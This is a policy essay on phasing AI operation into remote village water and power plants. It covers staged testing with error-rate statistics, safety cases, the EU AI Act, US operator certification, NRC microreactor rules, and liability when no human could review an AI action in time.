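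National governments have good reason to pay for protection against foreign attackers. A village can't deter them, and the agencies rank customers partly by their value to the military. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Tisdale recommended funding both travelling cyber specialists for rural water systems and AI tools designed for small utilities. The specialists would fit an arrangement rural Alaska already uses for pumps and boilers.

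The village benefits too, and should probably pay for part of it. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that the same preparations help in bad weather and other emergencies. Nobody knows how likely three months of isolation are, but most remote sites can expect to lose their link in a storm. A third trained resident, paper manuals and local logins would be worth having even if no foreign state ever attacked. The extra fuel and the escrow agreement are harder to justify on those grounds, so they are better candidates for public money.

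### Sharing the preparation

Pew describes how states encourage small water systems to share staff, contracts and finance, through arrangements ranging from voluntary agreements to mandatory mergers. Remote villages can't usefully connect their pipes, but 20 sites can buy the same controller, negotiate one contract and pay for one escrow deposit. One engineer can test a rebuild procedure once and teach it at every site. A supplier may also respond to a group representing 12,000 people when it would ignore a single village of 600.

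Sharing workers during a crisis is much less reliable. Staffing one post around the clock at all 20 sites would take 54 extra full-time people. A shared team of five relief workers could help two or three villages after a local failure if aircraft were flying, but most villages would get nobody if a satellite failure or a conflict isolated all 20 at once.

Whether the region or the village provides something should therefore depend on when it is needed. The region can share engineers, negotiations, training and software tests, because these are needed before the link fails. The fuel, the spare controller, the paper manuals and the third trained person must already be in the village when it fails.

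## Testing, approval and legal responsibility

Twenty sites that share an engineer and a supplier contract can also share the work of testing whether an AI system is fit to act. This helps because one village makes too few repair decisions to learn much about rare mistakes. Even with good evidence, somebody has to approve the system, and somebody has to be responsible for the harm if it goes wrong.

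### Five stages

CISA advises operators to test an AI system on equipment set aside for testing, then on realistic equipment outside the running plant, and only then in production. The example settlement could extend this into five stages, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | What the AI does | What allows promotion | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Diagnoses recorded faults, with no connection to the plant | 27 of 30 unseen faults right, no harmful proposal | Already at the bottom |
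| Silent running | Reads live data and records what it would do | A full winter and 300 decisions across the 20 sites, no harmful proposal | A harmful proposal |
| Advice | Makes suggestions to the operator, who decides | Another 300 decisions with no harmful suggestion, and reviewers catch 80% of planted errors | Wrong advice twice in a week |
| Action with a veto period | Announces an action and carries it out unless somebody objects | A winter with no harmful action, and a successful takeover in every drill | Somebody has to veto a harmful action |
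| Action within operating limits | Acts, then reports | Already at the top | The monitor blocks two actions in a day, or a remedy fails |

Each kind of action needs separate approval to move to the next stage. Starting the standby pump might reach the last stage after three winters, while for restarting the generator the AI might only ever give advice.

During silent running, the operator shouldn't see the AI's answers, because they might influence the decision. Even then, the comparison is incomplete, because if the operator switches pumps and the flow returns, nobody learns whether opening the valve, as the AI recommended, would have worked too. A specialist has to judge such cases, and shouldn't count agreement with a tired operator as proof that the AI was right.

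With a 30-minute veto period, more than a fifth of the actions would go ahead before anyone at the operations centre had answered, even on a quiet day. The log should list these actions as unreviewed. Some decisions, such as cutting power when the battery is low, leave no time for a veto, so people have to agree on them beforehand or leave them to a PLC.

### Three thousand decisions

Suppose the AI makes a harmful error with probability p in each decision, and the decisions are independent. The chance of n decisions without a harmful error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the owner needs a clean record so long that a system with that error rate would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

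(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Harmful errors below | Decisions needed without one | One site, 50 decisions a year | Twenty sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 years | 3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 600 years | 30 years |

A target of at most one harmful decision in 1,000 is not too strict. The 20 sites together make 1,000 repair decisions a year, so an AI that only just met the target would do harm at one of them about once a year.

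The test is also hard for good systems to pass. An AI with a true rate of one harmful error in 2,000 decisions, twice as good as required, would have a nearly 80% chance of making at least one in 3,000 decisions. If one error occurs, the owner needs about 4,700 decisions in total to reach the same confidence, which takes the group nearly five years.

Three years is optimistic, because one cold front can cause the same problem in several villages. If the 1,000 decisions a year come from 250 separate events, each affecting four sites in the same way, the group gets only 250 independent decisions a year and needs 12 years.

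Most of the recorded decisions also come from ordinary days. At two storm decisions per site each winter, 3,000 decisions include only 120 from storms. If all 120 are free of errors, that shows only that the storm error rate is below about 2.5%, which is 25 times the target.

### After an update

The 3,000 decisions are evidence only about the model that made them. A new model may fail on cases the old one handled well, so the record may no longer apply after an update, even if the new version scores better on average. The same is true after a change in the model's instructions, the manuals it searches or the sensors it reads. If the supplier updates the model every year, the group can never collect more than about 1,000 decisions on one version, which is enough to show a harmful error rate below one in 330.

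The operations centre can keep part of the old model's record by storing the readings behind every decision and giving the same readings to the new model. If the new model chooses the same action as the old one in 2,940 of 3,000 cases, the known results still apply to those cases, and a specialist has to judge only the other 60. A language model may answer differently each time, so the centre should run every case several times. The method works less well for an agent that acts in several steps, because if its first step differs from the old model's, the plant would have produced readings that nobody recorded.

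### What can replace years of experience

Similar sites can combine their records instead of each testing for longer. Twenty villages with the same pump, controller and type of sensor can reasonably pool their records for that pump. If three of them have older controllers that respond slowly, the operators of those three need separate evidence.

Simulation can produce 3,000 decisions in an afternoon and is a good way to find errors. However, a clean run shows a low error rate only for the faults that somebody thought to simulate. A clean run can justify moving from replay to silent running, but it cannot support the claim that the AI will make fewer than one harmful error in 1,000 real decisions.

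Narrow limits help most, because they reduce how much the owner has to prove about the AI. Suppose the AI proposes something harmful less than once in 100 decisions, and a separate controller lets through fewer than one in ten harmful commands. If they fail independently, harm follows less than once in 1,000 decisions. Showing the first rate with 95% confidence requires 299 decisions with no harmful proposal. For the second, the controller must refuse all 29 harmful commands sent to it on a test bench. Confidence in the combined figure is then about 90%, and the testing takes months instead of years.

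The weak point is that the controller may not be fully independent of the AI. A faulty temperature sensor, for example, may mislead both. Limits also can't protect against a harm that nobody thought of when writing them.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It divides the main claim into smaller ones that people can check. For the settlement, the main claim might be that the AI can safely start the standby circulation pump once, between October and May, if nobody answers within ten minutes.

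| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't do anything else to the plant | The controller refused all 29 bad commands | A new command on the AI's connection |
| A wrong start does little harm | The PLC stopped the pump within two minutes in an October test | A different pump |
| Wrong starts are rare | The silent-running record | A model update |
| The plant stays warm if the AI fails | A disconnection drill with the backup heater | A heater out of service |
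| Somebody can take over | Timed drills with the operator and the helper | A new operator |

The operator can tell from the last column when the approval has lapsed. In a village where operators often leave, the condition in the last row may fail first.

Whoever writes the argument usually wants approval and may collect only supporting evidence. An engineer from another region should therefore look for flaws in the argument, and the utility should pay that engineer the same whether or not they find any.

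Few standards would help the reviewer. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two documents from 2024 that are more relevant. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related functions, including non-AI safety functions for equipment that an AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe a system, take control from it and verify that they can do so. The first matches the design proposed for the settlement, but neither sets an acceptable error rate for a water plant.

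Grid-reliability rules don't cover isolated village power stations either. The North American standards, which require certified operators in the control rooms of large transmission systems, apply only to the high-voltage grid. The federal law behind them also exempts Alaska and Hawaii.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that a safety component is one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. According to the Act's introductory text, such components, for example water-pressure monitoring, protect people or infrastructure but aren't needed for the system to function. An AI that warns of freezing mains is therefore probably covered. One that runs the heating every day is harder to classify,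 although its failure could do more damage.

The Act doesn't forbid full automation. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Where appropriate, the system also needs built-in constraints that it can't override.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a village in northern Sweden set up like the example settlement, the deployer would probably be the utility or the company that runs the operations centre. The Act sets no maximum number of sites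 per overseer, so a regulator or a court would have to decide whether one person for 20 sites counts as enough support.

These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to critical infrastructure and the other uses the Act lists separately.

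Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act fits AI agents. It assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company puts it into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct. An agent that plans its own series of actions makes all three assumptions less reliable. Some agents will also fall outside the high-risk rules, because classification depends on the provider's intended use. A general office assistant that an operator starts using to diagnose boiler faults might be one.

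### Certified water operators

In the United States, under guidelines the EPA issued in 1999, states require a certified operator to be responsible for each community water system. Anyone who makes process decisions that affect public health through water quality or quantity must also be certified. An AI can't be certified, but if it only takes actions from a narrow list the operator approved beforehand, there is a good argument that the operator made the decision. That argument is much weaker if the AI chooses a disinfectant dose itself.

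The guidelines call for a certified operator to be available on every shift, but not necessarily at the plant. The Ten State Standards, published jointly by ten American states and Ontario, include a more detailed policy on unattended surface water plants. It calls for a daily visit and a certified operator on standby within a reasonable response time who can control the plant remotely. Before leaving the plant unattended, the owner must run a trial of at least six months with an operator on duty.

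The settlement could meet these conditions on most days because its operator lives ten minutes away, but an operations centre two days' travel away could not meet them on its own. A helper who fills in when the operator is ill also needs a certificate, and most Alaskan village systems have no certified backup.

### Remote operation of microreactors

Nuclear regulators have traditionally required licensed operators on site, so any loosening of their rules is a useful comparison. Microreactors are small nuclear reactors, usually of 20 MW or less, that developers hope to sell to remote communities, mines and military bases. Stevens, Oncken and colleagues argued in *Opportunities and Challenges for Remote Microreactor Operations* (2023) that remote operation might decide whether these reactors can compete on cost, because qualified staff are hard to find in such places. At that time, nobody had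 operated a reactor remotely, and no American regulations covered the practice.

Stevens and colleagues recommended that early systems focus more on autonomous monitoring than on autonomous control. A person would order a reduction in power, and the system would work out how to position the reactor's control drums. On the six-level scale they present, a highly automated reactor still needs an on-site supervisor ready to take over. The supervisor can be off site only at the top level.

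New rules from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. Under these rules, the law firm Perkins Coie explains, plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident may use "generally licensed" operators instead of operators the NRC licenses individually.

The NRC proposed a second set, for smaller reactors, in May 2026. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a reactor qualifies only if the radiation dose at the site boundary in an accident would stay within 1 rem, about three years' natural background radiation in the United States, and the reactor contains no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material. Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could plan for off-site or autonomous operation, with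 staffing rules that reflect the operators' smaller role. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) gives 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule, which may differ from the proposal.

Under both sets of rules, the regulator relaxes staffing requirements only after the designer has limited what can happen if nobody acts. A water regulator could take the same approach. In October, the settlement could switch off the AI, disconnect the satellite link and check whether the thermostat and backup heater keep the plant above 5°C for two days without anyone touching the controls. An engineer would then calculate whether they could do the same at −45°C. The plant would need less supervision only if they could, however accurate the AI was.

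The comparison between small reactors and water plants is limited because designers want the reactors to shut down and cool without help, whereas a water plant in winter has to keep producing heat.

The new rules also rest on little experience. SEJ's *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era* notes that no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the NRC published its proposal. *Part 57*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, warns that the assumptions about remote and autonomous operation will help determine whether the rule works or creates "a new set of boundary problems".

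Under the proposal, matters that the NRC has settled for one reactor would also stay settled for later applications with the same design, so reviewers could concentrate on each site. Twenty villages with identical pumps and controllers could ask a state regulator for the same treatment, though the regulator would still have to check each village's wiring, staff and backup heater.

### When the overseer could not have reviewed the decision

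Suppose the settlement's battery runs low in a storm, and the AI cuts power to a house on the agreed list. A resident who moved in the week before depends on an oxygen machine and is badly hurt. The operations centre's rules name the person on duty as the overseer, but the AI's message was twelfth in the queue when the power went off.

Several people contributed to what happened. The village didn't update the list, a manager gave one person 20 sites, and the supplier built an AI that did not check whether anyone in the house needed power. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, and argue that AI agents widen the gaps between what the model developer, the system builder and the user know. CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety, and tells owners to define roles in advance to prevent disputes after an accident, but this doesn't settle which humans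 are responsible.

It would be wrong to blame the person on duty, who could not have reached the twelfth message in time however careful they were. A fairer rule would assign each failure to whoever could have prevented it. Reviewers would answer for decisions they opened and had time to check. The owner of the operations centre would answer for decisions nobody opened, because it chose how many sites to give each reviewer. The utility would answer for the list, and the supplier for any difference between what it promised and what it delivered.

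This rule needs a log that shows when each request arrived, when somebody opened it, which readings they saw and how long they looked. CISA also recommends recording the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell who issued a command. The centre might press reviewers to open every request quickly, which would move the blame back to them. The time they spend on each request and the share of planted errors they catch would expose that.

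Responsibility is worth little to an injured person if the responsible party can't pay. If residents own the utility, damages of $3 million would cost the settlement's 600 people, including the victim's family, $5,000 each. European countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. It lets an injured person claim damages from a product's maker without proving negligence, though they must still show that the product was defective. Elsewhere, before signing the contract, a village should ask who insures the AI's decisions and whether the policy covers actions that no person reviewed.

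### Strict staffing rules and places with no staff

The case for requiring a certified person on site is strong. The Canadian government blames poor operation for nearly half of the long-term drinking water advisories on First Nations reserves. A staffing rule also protects the operator's job from a council that hopes software will be cheaper, which matters because a village may need years to replace its last trained resident. A firm rule also gives the village grounds to demand money for training and wages.

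But a village can't comply with a staffing rule if it can't find a qualified operator. If Alaska closed every village water system whose primary operator lacks the right certificate, it would close nearly half of them, and residents would have to haul their own water, some of it untreated. Requiring somebody at the plant around the clock would also be expensive. At $30 an hour, it would cost about $262,000 a year, or $437 for each resident of the settlement. The Breakthrough Institute similarly says that applying rules written for large plants to small reactors may add cost and delay without a matching gain in safety.

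The NRC's proposal includes a minor compromise between these positions, which keeps a duty but adapts the method to places with few staff. Workers at small reactors would still have to pass drug and alcohol tests, but some sites could collect the samples over a video link. A water regulator could likewise require a certified operator to be responsible for every plant, but allow that operator to work remotely for a year while a resident trains for the certificate. The plant would first have to pass the two-day test without human action.

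Temporary permissions tend to become permanent, particularly where ending them would close the only water plant. The regulator could publish each permission every year, with the trainee's name and the date of the next examination. If a village has had three trainees in three years, it probably needs to address the wages it offers before it works on the software.
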